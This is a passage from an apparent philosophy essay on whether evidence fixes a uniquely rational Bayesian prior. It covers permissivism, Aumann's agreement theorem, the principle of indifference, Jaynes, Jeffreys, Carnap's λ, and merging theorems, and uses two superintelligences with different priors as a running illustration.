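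Each scholar relies on a prior to do this calculation, so the calculation cannot justify the prior. Ye (2019) reports a reply from defenders of uniqueness, that appealing to standards only moves the arbitrariness from the beliefs to the standards. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, agrees with Schoenfield that standards matter but thinks Schoenfield's answer fails.

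Meacham doubts that uniqueness would lead reasoners to the truth any better. Evidence can mislead a reasoner who starts from the only rational prior, too. Allowing more priors makes the worst rational credence less accurate and the best one more accurate, and White's argument gives no reason to judge a theory by the worst. Still, the rejoinder has some force when designers choose a machine's first prior. The machine has no earlier credences on which to base a preference among priors, so the choice reflects the designers' standards.

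### Schultheis's argument from dominated credences

Suppose the evidence in Matt's trial makes any credence in the defendant's guilt from 0.3 to 0.7 rational, and his is 0.3. Schultheis argues that Matt's position is unstable because he cannot tell exactly where the rational range begins, just as people cannot tell the height of a distant tree to the inch. In a simplified version, Matt thinks the lower limit could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

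| Possible lower limit | Is 0.3 rational? | Is 0.4 rational? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | No | Yes |

A credence of 0.4 is rational in every row, while 0.3 is irrational in one. Schultheis calls 0.3 a dominated credence and holds that nobody should keep a credence that might be irrational when another is certain to be rational. That would make 0.3 irrational, which contradicts the assumption about the range. The same reasoning applies to the edge of any other range wide enough to have credences in the middle that are certain to be rational.

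Uniqueness avoids the problem. If 0.5 is the only rational credence, Matt should believe that the rational credence is near 0.5, but he should not be certain that any particular number is rational, so none dominates. Extreme permissivism also avoids the problem, because Matt would be certain that every coherent credence is rational. A very narrow range of rational credences avoids it too, since Matt would not be certain that any number in the range is rational.

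*Uniqueness and Modesty* (Bradley 2021) defends permissivism against this argument, although Bradley leans towards uniqueness. The argument needs Matt to be certain that credences in the middle are rational and uncertain about those at the edge. Bradley thinks Matt should not be certain about any of them, because he might have taken a drug that disrupts reasoning and leaves no noticeable trace, and even an oracle that confirmed 0.5 might be a demon in disguise. If Matt did have direct enough access to the principles of rationality to be certain that 0.5 is rational, he should be certain about 0.3 too. No credence is dominated in either case.

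An ideal reasoner might have this kind of access, and Schultheis grants that it might then escape the argument. But Schultheis finds it strange that ideal reasoners would have many options when ordinary people have only one, since permissivists usually present their view as a relief from excessive demands on ordinary people. Bradley replies that permissivism is about the relation between evidence and hypotheses, so human limitations were never a good reason to accept it.

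Bradley's reply defeats the argument as Schultheis states it. But Matt could be uncertain whether each credence is rational and still think 0.5 is more likely to be rational than 0.3. A rule to adopt the credence most likely to be rational would then move him to the middle again. Permissivists would have to reject that rule, perhaps by saying that Matt's own standards matter more than a small difference in how likely two credences are to be rational. A superintelligence would face the same choice, because it could not calculate the limits of the range of rational credences exactly.

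### Forrester's demand for an explanation

Forrester asks moderate permissivists why some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational credence and others do not, and what sets the limits when they do. If every credence from 0.6 to 0.8 is rational, something should explain why 0.8 is rational and 0.800001 is not. Permissivists say that evidence is often too limited to determine a single rational credence, but their view implies that the same evidence determines both the upper and lower limits of a range.

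Extreme permissivists can use coherence to explain the few limits they place on rational belief. But they must accept that someone with ordinary evidence could rationally be almost certain that the moon is made of cheese. Forrester argues that Schoenfield and Kelly only relocate the problem of explaining the limits. If people can rationally weigh simplicity against explanatory strength in different ways, there must be a last acceptable weighting, and someone has to explain why the next one is unacceptable.

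Permissivists could answer that the limits on rational credence are vague, like the limits of baldness. Forrester rejects this with a principle similar to Schultheis's, that a reasoner should always prefer a clearly rational credence to a borderline one. This would make borderline credences irrational and the limits sharp again. Permissivists could also say that the limits are sharp but nobody knows where they are. Forrester replies that if ignorance can explain why the limits look blurred, it can also explain why several credences look rational when only one is. Uniqueness combined with ignorance would be the simpler theory.

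These are serious difficulties, but uniqueness has a similar one. Its defenders have to explain why 0.7 is rational and 0.700001 is not, even though they don't have to sort cases into permissive and impermissive. This is Schoenfield's complaint about brute facts. A principle that selected a single prior would answer it and give uniqueness a clear advantage, and several philosophers and statisticians have proposed such principles. Without one, neither side can explain why it draws the line between rational and irrational probabilities where it does.

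### What impermissive Bayesianism requires

Meacham shows that, for Bayesians, uniqueness requires that each reasoner have only one rational prior and that this prior be the same for all possible reasoners. A theory could meet the first condition but not the second, for instance by making each reasoner's prior depend on its surroundings. Two machines might then each have only one rational prior and still disagree after conditioning on the same evidence.

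Before any evidence arrived, the single prior would need a probability for every combination of statements that a reasoner could ever consider, including statements about chickens, the authorship of manuscripts and how data might enter a dataset. Many such priors are coherent and agree with known chances. Meacham notes that most impermissive Bayesians therefore add a principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities in some specified way. Meacham finds White's defense of one such principle unsuccessful.

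Uniqueness, if true, implies that a correct prior exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Titelbaum argues that observation could not reveal it, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In Meacham's version, something is grue if it is green and people observed it before 2020, or if it is blue and they did not. Every emerald observed before 2020 was green, and so also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict these observations equally well, so any preference for green has to come from the prior. A reasoner needs to know which predicates to prefer before it can tell what its observations support, so it must either know this without evidence or remain unable to tell. Titelbaum finds both options unattractive and rejects uniqueness. A defender of uniqueness could accept the first option, but would then have to explain how a reasoner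 could know which predicates to prefer by reason alone.

A machine that starts close to the correct prior may still end up far from the correct probability. Suppose the correct prior for some hypothesis is one in a thousand, and the machine starts at one in a million. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the correct probability is about 50% and the machine's is about 0.1%.

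### Two superintelligences with the same evidence

Suppose two superintelligences condition on the same dataset and disagree about the manuscript as much as the two scholars do, at 15% and 67%, only because their priors were 1% and 10%.

Both answers may be fully rational if moderate permissivism is true, but if uniqueness is true, at most one of them is, and perhaps neither. A historian who consulted the machines would be in the same position either way, because neither thesis shows which number is better.

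The machines could try to compromise. Jackson and LaFore describe a dispute about whether people should become less confident when they learn that an equally reliable person with the same evidence disagrees. The philosopher David Christensen thinks they should, while Kelly thinks they need not. If the machines averaged their current credences, both would arrive at 41%. If they had averaged their priors before the test and then conditioned on the match, both would have arrived at 51%. Other ways of averaging give the same result whether the machines average before or after the test, but the machines would first have to agree to use one. Bayes's rule does not require them to compromise.

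Agreement between the machines also would not show that the evidence allows only one rational probability. If one company built both and gave them the same prior, they would agree whether or not other priors were rational.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

A well-known theorem may seem to rule out this kind of disagreement. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have very different evidence.

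A small example based on Aumann's shows how this works. Exactly one of four equally probable possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, is true. Statement A is true in possibilities 1 and 4. The first reasoner learns only whether the truth is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and the second learns only whether it is 4. Both know what kind of information the other receives. Suppose possibility 1 is true. The first reasoner then knows the truth is 1 or 2 and has a credence of 1/2 in A. The second knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and has a credence of 1/3.

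The second reasoner announces 1/3, so the first learns that possibility 4 is false. If possibility 3 were true, the first reasoner would now be certain of it and would lower its credence in A to 0. Instead, it announces 1/2 again. The second reasoner concludes that possibility 3 is false too, and raises its credence to 1/2. They now agree, although they exchanged only their credences.

The proof is short. Let P be the strongest statement that is common knowledge, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two posteriors for A. P divides into separate cases that the first reasoner can tell apart, and its posterior for A is q₁ in every one of them. The probability of A within each case is therefore q₁ times the probability of the case. Adding up the cases gives

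p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P)

The same steps for the second reasoner give

p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P)

Since p(P) is not zero, q₁ and q₂ must be equal. But this last step works only because p is the same function in both equations. If the reasoners have different priors, p₁ and p₂, the equations become

p₁(A and P) = q₁ × p₁(P)

p₂(A and P) = q₂ × p₂(P)

Nothing in them makes q₁ equal to q₂. The two superintelligences can announce 15% and 67% to each other forever without either changing its probability, because each already knows the other's evidence and prior.

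The theorem therefore cannot show that two superintelligences must share a prior, since it assumes that they do. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2015), explain common priors as believing the same thing given the same information. If two machines have identical evidence, assuming a common prior already assumes the agreement that the theorem was supposed to establish, because conditioning alone would make them agree.

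Aumann assumes a common prior and attributes the main argument for it to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi held that people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, which is close to uniqueness. Aumann considers whether the theorem counts against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions continue to disagree. He thinks this evidence is inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

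The theorem still helps diagnose a disagreement. If two machines have common knowledge of their posteriors and those posteriors differ, either they started from different priors or at least one of them conditioned incorrectly.

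## Rules that try to fix the prior by reason alone

Two machines could be sure of sharing a prior if reason alone determined which prior to have. The economist John Maynard Keynes defended a view of this kind in *The Meaning of Probability* (1921), which compares probability to distance. A statement is probable only relative to some body of knowledge, just as a place is distant only from somewhere else. But the distance between two places does not depend on anyone's opinion, and Keynes thought the same was true of the probability of a statement on given evidence. In his view, people who say that Darwin's evidence makes natural selection probable mean that a logical relation holds between the evidence and the theory, weaker than proof but just as objective, and not merely that they feel inclined to believe the theory.

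Keynes thought that nobody could define this relation in simpler terms and that people have to recognize it by reflecting on arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Frank Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relations and that other people disagreed about them. Ramsey pointed to very simple pairs of statements, such as "This is red" and "That is red". The logical probability of one given the other should be among the easiest to see, but nobody claims to know it. Keynes conceded much of this in 1931, after Ramsey's death.

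Ramsey's reply does not prove that the relations don't exist, since most people also can't see at a glance that a difficult theorem follows from its axioms. But a mathematician can write out a proof for others to check, and Keynes's view needed a similar way to work out probabilities that people cannot see directly.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when a reasoner knows no reason to favor one over another. If the reasoner knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets a probability of 1/3. Leibniz stated a version of the principle in 1678, and Keynes gave it its name, although he distrusted it.

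*Indifference*, a chapter of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, recounts some early successes. In the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli noted that the orbits of the six known planets all lay within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, although they could have tilted by up to 90. If every tilt is equally probable, each planet has a 1/12 chance of lying that close, and all six together have a chance of about 3 in 10 million. Bernoulli concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance. The naturalist Buffon calculated the probability that a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart would cross a line. He treated all angles and distances as equally probable and got 1/π, or about 32%, and later experiments agreed closely.

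Buffon's result depends partly on how people drop needles, even though it looks like a fact about the world discovered by reason alone. Someone who carefully laid each needle parallel to the lines would almost never get a crossing, and only experience shows that ordinary throws are different.

Van Fraassen's best-known example shows that the principle can also contradict itself. In the encyclopedia's version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and a reasoner wants the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. A cube with half-foot sides has faces of 1/4 square foot and a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so the reasoner can ask the same question in terms of side length, face area or volume.

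| Quantity the reasoner treats as uniform | The question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side length, from 0 to 1 | Is it under 1/2? | 1/2 |
| Face area, from 0 to 1 | Is it under 1/4? | 1/4 |
| Volume, from 0 to 1 | Is it under 1/8? | 1/8 |

The three questions are about the same cubes, and other answers are possible too. A uniform prior over the nth power of the side gives (1/2)ⁿ, so a suitable choice of n produces any probability between 0 and 1. The principle is supposed to work without evidence, so it can't use information about the factory. That information might help, since a machine that cuts bars at random lengths differs from one that pours random amounts of metal.

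The same problem arises with a finite list. A ball from an urn could be white, red or blue, which suggests 1/3 for white, or it could be white or some other color, which suggests 1/2. Physics has a real example. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If the particles are distinct, there are four arrangements, and the probability that both are in the same state is 1/2. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. Photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first. A physicist who relied on indifference could have chosen any of the three lists.

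The principle may also be circular. A reasoner almost always has some relevant evidence, so the principle has to cover cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "evenly balanced" most obviously means that the alternatives are equally probable given the evidence, which is what the reasoner was trying to find out.

A more careful version applies only to names. If swapping two symbols leaves all the reasoner's information the same, it should leave the probabilities the same too. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) states this version for a formal language and calls it so natural that it could have been part of the definition of an inductive theory, but leaves it optional, partly because a logic that required it could not reproduce all of modern probability theory. This version works for the three doors, whose labels mean nothing,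 but it doesn't choose between length and volume, because swapping names doesn't turn one into the other.

### Jaynes on symmetry and maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to fix indifference by applying it to whole problems instead of single outcomes. A reasoner with the same knowledge in two problems should give the same probabilities in both. It therefore looks for every change that leaves a problem essentially the same. Then it looks for a prior that none of these changes would alter, and sometimes there is only one.

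For the cubes, suppose that nothing in the problem depends on the unit of length. The range from 1/8 to 1/4 of a foot should then have the same probability as the range from 1/4 to 1/2, because a change of unit can turn one into the other. A prior with this property gives the same answer for lengths, areas and volumes, so the contradiction disappears. But there are infinitely many such ranges between one foot and zero, each half as long as the last, and if they all have the same probability, the total cannot be 1. The reasoner has to add a minimum size, and the answer depends on which minimum they choose. If the smallest possible side is 0.1 feet, the probability of a side under half a foot is 70%. If it is 0.01 feet, the probability is 85%.

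With Jaynes's condition, the reasoner no longer gets different answers by redescribing the same cubes. But applying the condition requires already knowing which changes leave the problem the same. For instance, a reasoner who knows that the factory sells dice has reason to treat one centimeter differently from one meter.

Jaynes's other rule, the principle of maximum entropy, tells a reasoner to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what it already knows. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

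−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47. If the reasoner knows only the list of outcomes, the maximum-entropy rule gives them equal probabilities, as indifference does. The rule can also use partial information, such as that a die's rolls average 4.5, where a fair die's would average 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have that average. In the one with the highest entropy, the probabilities rise with each face, from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

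To apply this rule, the reasoner needs a list of outcomes and a set of constraints. If the list is "six" and "not six", and there are no constraints, a six gets a probability of 1/2. If the list is infinite, like the whole numbers, no set of probabilities is the most spread out, because there is always another that is more spread out. The reasoner must then add another constraint, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no general theory of which one to add.

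The choice of list can even determine whether the reasoner learns. If the list contains the possible sequences of black and non-black ravens, maximum entropy gives the prior of the reasoner who learns nothing from seeing a hundred black ravens. It gives the prior of the reasoner who does learn if the list contains the possible proportions of black ravens instead.

### Jeffreys's prior

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and another early defender of logical probability, proposed a prior in 1946 that does not depend on how the reasoner describes the unknown quantity. It gives more weight to values that data can easily tell apart. For a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads, the weight at each θ is proportional to

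1 / √(θ(1 − θ))

A run of tosses distinguishes a 0.01 chance of heads from 0.02 more easily than 0.50 from 0.51, so Jeffreys's prior is higher near 0 and 1. It gives a probability of about 20% to chances below 0.1, where a uniform prior gives 10%. Someone who described the coin by its odds, or by the square of the chance, and applied Jeffreys's general rule to that quantity would end up with the same probabilities for the coin. With a uniform prior, the probabilities depend on which quantity is used, which causes the problem in the cube factory example.

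To apply the rule, the reasoner must already have a statistical model that gives the probability of every possible result for each value of the unknown quantity. It must also know the plan of the experiment. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, and gets nine black balls and then a white one. If the plan was to make ten draws, Jeffreys's prior gives the next ball about a 14% probability of being white. If the plan was to stop at the first white ball, the probability is about 10%. For any given mix of balls in the urn, this sequence is equally probable under both plans, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. But a reasoner's opinion about the urn before the first draw should surely not depend on when someone plans to stop drawing.

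Statisticians can still use the rule as a convention, because people who agree on a model and a plan will get the same answer. But the author of an unsigned manuscript is not a parameter in an agreed model, and most statements people would put to a superintelligence are more like the manuscript than the urn.

### Carnap's λ

Rudolf Carnap made the most systematic attempt to turn Keynes's logical relation into something people could calculate. He started with a simple formal language that names individuals and their properties. Suppose it describes three balls, each white or black. There are eight complete descriptions, from "all three are white" to "all three are black". If each has a probability of 1/8, learning that the first ball is white leaves the probability that the third is white at 1/2.

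Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible number of white balls. Three, two, one and none each get 1/4, and the descriptions with the same number share that 1/4 equally. "All white" therefore gets 1/4, while each of the three descriptions with two white balls gets 1/12. The first ball is white with probability 1/2, and the first and third are both white with probability 1/4 + 1/12, or 1/3. Learning that the first ball is white therefore raises the probability that the third is white from 1/2 to 2/3. Carnap considered this prior simple and natural, but infinitely many other priors also allow a reasoner to learn.

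He later put a whole family of them into one formula. After n draws, of which nᵢ had color i, the probability that the next ball has color i is

(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where k is the number of colors and λ is a positive number. The reasoner behaves as if it had already seen λ imaginary draws, divided equally among the colors. Carnap derived the formula from axioms for three or more colors. For two colors, he had to assume its form. The table shows what happens with two colors when every draw is white.

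| λ | After 10 white balls | After 100 white balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a fixed number of draws, λ = 1 gives the same answers as Jeffreys's prior. Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, which the reasoner who reaches 101/102 for ravens uses. As λ grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule of the reasoner who never learns.

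It is hard to see how reason alone could fix λ. Symmetry doesn't help, because the formula treats all balls alike and all colors alike whatever λ is. The most accurate λ depends on what is in the urn. If 90% of the balls are white, a λ of about 0.56 gives the smallest average squared error in estimating that proportion, however many draws there are. If 60% are white, the best value is 24. If exactly half are white, larger values are always better. So choosing λ for accuracy requires knowing whether the urn holds mostly one color or a more even mix, which is what the reasoner is drawing balls to find out.

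The reasoner could instead learn λ from experience. Suppose it starts with equal credence in λ = 2 and λ = 20. Ten white balls in a row have a probability of about 9% with λ = 2 and 0.5% with λ = 20, so the draws favor 2 by about 20 to 1, and the probability of another white ball is about 90%. This is sensible, and a machine that had studied thousands of urns could learn which values work well for them. But it would first need a prior over λ, and whatever it learned from the urns would not come from reason alone.

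Carnap's formula also gives zero probability to any law of nature with infinitely many instances, whatever the value of λ and however much finite evidence supports the law. With λ = 2, after ten white balls, the probability that the next hundred are all white is about 10%. For the next ten thousand it is about 0.1%, and for an endless series it is zero. A reasoner can avoid this result by reserving some probability for "every ball is white" at the start, but then it has to decide how much. After ten white balls, a reserve of 1% grows to 10%, while a reserve of 10% grows to 55%.

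The answers also depend on the language. After ten white balls, with λ = 2, a reasoner that distinguishes white, red and blue gives a probability of 0.89 that the next ball is white, while one that distinguishes only white from black gives 0.92. The philosopher Imre Lakatos noted that scientific progress often changes the language of science, and each change would alter Carnap's probabilities. Goodman's "grue" makes the dependence on language a worse problem, because nothing in a language's grammar shows which predicates a reasoner should project into the future.

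### Attractive principles that conflict

Researchers in pure inductive logic, a branch of mathematical logic that grew out of Carnap's work, have studied whether adding more principles to his would leave only one prior. They imagine an agent with no evidence and a language whose symbols have no meaning yet. They then propose principles that a rational agent might follow and work out which priors satisfy them. Paris and Vencovská (2018), in *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic*, say that if all the proposed principles were consistent with one another, this would give some support to White's uniqueness thesis, at least in this very simple setting. The principles are not all consistent, and although choosing a compatible subset helps, it rarely leaves a single prior.

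One of these conflicts involves reasoning by analogy. Suppose the language has three properties, so that each ball is white or not, large or not, and wooden or not. It seems reasonable that seeing a large white glass ball should make a large white wooden ball more probable next than seeing a small black glass ball would, because the first is more similar to it. It also seems reasonable that the probabilities should stay the same if we rename the balls, swap one property with another, or swap a property with its opposite. With one property, almost every prior that meets these symmetry conditions also respects analogy. With two, only a handful do, and they have no other obvious attractions, while with three or more, no prior meets the symmetry conditions and respects analogy.

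The principle of analogy in this result applies whatever the reasoner has already learned, including incomplete information about earlier balls. One could restrict it to cases where the reasoner has complete descriptions of the earlier balls. But Paris and Vencovská know of no prior that satisfies even this version when there are three or more properties, and they suggest that there may be none.

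Some priors satisfy the principle for any number of properties if similarity is defined differently. Under the new definition, one ball is closer to a target than another only if it shares with the target everything that the other does, and something more. If the principle also lets the closer ball give the same support as the other, then adding a few conditions, mostly symmetries, leaves exactly the priors in Carnap's family. Every positive λ is still allowed, so the reasoner again has to choose one.

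In *Symmetry's End?* (2011), Paris and Vencovská examine van Fraassen's slogan that essentially similar problems must have essentially similar solutions. In their formal setting, the usual paradoxes of indifference disappear, but new ones arise that the two consider impossible to repair. They conclude that symmetry alone is too generous a basis for rational probabilities.

*A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, a draft by the philosopher John Norton, extends the argument from priors to all judgments of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Norton argues that any nontrivial calculus keeps giving inconsistent strengths of support as people refine the list of possibilities in different ways. A subjective Bayesian can break the symmetry behind this argument by choosing a prior arbitrarily. Norton thinks this response fails too, but even if it worked,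 it would not help someone looking for a prior that reason requires.

These results rule out some combinations of principles, but they do not show that all priors are equally good. A philosopher could still argue that one of the conflicting principles is not a requirement of reason, though that argument would need support from outside the mathematics. Van Fraassen considers it settled that no logical ground, including indifference, assigns a unique probability, and later work on inductive logic gives no reason to reopen the question.

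### An objective prior without a recipe

Timothy Williamson, who identifies evidence with knowledge, defends an objective prior without offering a rule for calculating it. He assumes an initial probability distribution P, which measures something like how plausible hypotheses are in themselves before any investigation. The probability of a hypothesis h on total evidence e is P(h | e). P is not anyone's credence. Williamson also denies that the form of sentences determines P, so Carnap's difficulties do not refute his view. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he resists demands for an operational definition, arguing that mathematicians made progress with sets before they could define "set" and that philosophers can likewise start with a vague but powerful notion and refine it as they go.

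Once part of P is known, the theory can correct common sense by showing that two pieces of evidence that each strongly support a claim can together disprove it. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson imagines a number chosen at random from 1 to 100. One reliable report says that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50, which makes the probability that it is odd 25/26. Another says that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50, which also gives 25/26. Together, the reports prove that the number is 50 and therefore even. But these probabilities come from the random choice of number, and no random choice determined who wrote the manuscript.

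P might exist even though we have no recipe for it. No algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, yet most mathematicians think that each one is true or false. But proofs settle a great many statements of arithmetic, whereas the axioms of probability allow a prior of either 1% or 10% for the manuscript. People agree in rejecting some priors, but that doesn't determine which of these two is correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, doubt that evidential probabilities exist at all.

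If Williamson is right, a statement has an objective probability on a given body of evidence, which partly supports the original claim. A machine with a different prior could then be wrong about that probability even if it conditioned correctly. But he allows that what counts as intrinsically plausible can vary with context, so the same statement and evidence might not have the same probability in every discussion. A designer who wanted to build P into a machine would also have only informed judgments of plausibility to work from, and Ramsey's objection began with such judgments.

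Williamson also denies that the probability of a statement on our evidence is always the credence that a perfectly rational being with that evidence would have. On our evidence, it is very probable that no perfectly rational beings exist. A perfectly rational being would know that at least one exists, because it would be aware of itself, so it could not have exactly our evidence. The dispute is still open, since the philosopher Anna-Maria Eder has defended explaining evidential probabilities through ideal credences. If Williamson is right, a superintelligence could calculate how probable a statement is on everything people know and still rationally have a different credence in it.

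## When more evidence removes the effect of the prior

The second premise can hold without a uniquely rational prior if the evidence removes the effect of differences between priors. Many Bayesians rely on this idea. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that this effect of evidence was one reason people call empirical research objective. But Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that even an endless stream of shared evidence doesn't guarantee that ideally rational agents will avoid polarization.

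A coin of unknown bias shows the idea at its best. Suppose two reasoners have priors from the beta family. A reasoner with the prior Beta(a, b) predicts as if it had already seen a heads and b tails, so after h heads in n tosses, its probability that the next toss lands heads is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

A neutral reasoner starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all biases as equally probable, and a heads-leaning reasoner starts with Beta(50, 1). The table gives their predictions for the next toss if exactly half of the tosses so far have landed heads.

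| Tosses so far | Neutral, Beta(1, 1) | Heads-leaning, Beta(50, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

A prior worth fifty imaginary heads outweighs ten real tosses but hardly matters after ten thousand. Conditioning still preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, as it did for the two scholars. The reasoners' probabilities converge because the tosses make any bias outside a narrow range around 0.5 very improbable, and within a narrow enough range the two priors have almost the same shape.

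The reasoners may still disagree about other questions. After 10,000 tosses, the neutral reasoner gives about a 40% probability that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is above 0.5012, and the heads-leaning reasoner gives about 60%. After a million tosses, half of them heads, they disagree by at most about 2 percentage points on any statement of this kind.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The largest disagreement between two reasoners is called the total variation distance. For two priors P and Q, it is

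d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| for any statement A

Strictly, the distance is the smallest number that no such difference exceeds. It is 0 if the reasoners agree about everything and 1 if they disagree as much as possible. For the coin reasoners, it is about 0.19 after 10,000 tosses.

The theorem also requires some initial agreement. P must be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that every statement with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This allows large disagreements. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, P can give a statement a probability of 0.99 while Q gives it 0.01, but P cannot give it 0.000001 while Q gives it 0.

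David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved their theorem in 1962. Suppose that two reasoners receive the same growing stream of evidence, and that the whole stream would settle every statement they consider. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be their posteriors after n observations. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then

d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 as n grows, almost surely according to P

The two reasoners' credences then merge. If Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, both reasoners are certain that their credences will merge. The two coin priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other.

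"Almost surely" means that the result holds for every sequence of data except perhaps those in a set to which P gives probability zero (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Such sequences can still occur. If a fair coin is tossed forever, each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, but one of them will happen. More importantly, the reasoner's own prior determines which sets of sequences have probability zero, and that prior may be wrong.

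### Convergence to the truth

Two reasoners' credences could merge on a falsehood, so Bayesians also rely on a theorem by Joseph Doob about convergence to the truth. As Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Deceptive Credences*, a reasoner is almost sure that its credence in a hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem applies to hypotheses that the whole stream of data would settle. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for the sentences of a formal language in 1982, along with a merging theorem.

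Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, explains the theorem by comparing a reasoner's credence to a gambler's money in a fair game. The reasoner does not expect its credence to rise or fall on average. For example, the manuscript scholar who starts at 10% gives a match a probability of 13.5%. A match would raise the scholar's credence to 67%, and without one it would fall to about 1%. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the original 10%.

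If a credence kept swinging below 30% and back above 70%, someone could treat it as the price of a bet, buy whenever it was low, sell whenever it was high, and expect an unlimited profit. No strategy can do this in a fair game, so the reasoner gives endless swings a probability of zero. The credence must therefore settle down, and if the data eventually determine whether the hypothesis is true, the credence approaches 100% if it is true and 0% if it is false.

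But the game is fair only according to the reasoner's own prior. The reasoner who was sure that a fair coin's chance of heads was either 0.4 or 0.6 started out certain that its credences would settle down, but they will swing forever. As the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980, the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it.

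### How long merging takes

The theorems also set no limit on how much evidence merging takes. A reasoner with the prior Beta(1,000,000, 1) still gives heads a probability of 0.995 after 10,000 tosses, half of them heads. This reasoner will eventually merge with the neutral one, but for any number of tosses, there is a beta prior strong enough that the tosses would barely change the reasoner's probability. Neth notes that long-run results don't address worries about subjectivity in the short run.

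Two reasoners' probabilities can move further apart before they converge. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, two reasoners give a statement G probabilities of 10% and 90%. They agree that a coin is fair and that its toss has nothing to do with G. Let A be the statement that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Both reasoners give A a probability of 50%. Then they see the coin land heads. A is now true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for A become 10% and 90%.

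The two scholars agreed that a match had a likelihood ratio of 18. Here, the two reasoners disagree about G, so one gives heads a likelihood ratio of 1/9 for A and the other gives it a ratio of 9. In general, evidence moves two credences further apart in opposite directions when the reasoner with the lower credence has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the other has one above 1. If they start with equal credences, as here, it doesn't matter which reasoner has which ratio. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that polarization after finite shared evidence doesn't show that anyone was irrational.

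### Priors that disagree about what is possible

Absolute continuity can fail for reasoners who seem very similar. Carnap's formula gives zero probability to "every ball is white" in an endless series of draws. Suppose one reasoner uses the formula with λ = 2, and another does the same but reserves 1% of its credence for the law that every ball is white. Suppose also that every ball they draw is white.

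| White balls so far | Credence in the law with no reserve | Credence in the law with a 1% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 99.9% |

The two have seen the same balls, but the total variation distance between their probability distributions approaches 1, the largest possible value. Yet after 1,000 white balls, both give a probability of at least 99.9% that the next ball will be white. So they can disagree as much as possible, by this measure, about a law covering an endless series and still almost agree on any prediction that people could check soon.

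Nielsen and Stewart prove a general result about such cases, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any prior P can be split into two parts in relation to another prior Q:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

P is a mixture of Pᵃ, with weight δ, and Pˢ, with weight 1 − δ. Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ gives probability 1 to an event that has probability 0 under Q. Suppose every finite body of evidence with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q, and the full stream of evidence would settle every statement. Then P gives probability δ to merging, 1 − δ to the distance approaching 1, and 0 to anything in between, such as the distance settling at 0.6.

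For the reasoner with the reserve, δ is 0.99. It gives a 99% probability to eventually seeing a black ball, at which point it would drop the law and agree exactly with the other reasoner. It gives the remaining 1% to endless polarization. The reasoner with no reserve is certain that their opinions will merge, because its prior gives zero probability to everything its rival's prior does.

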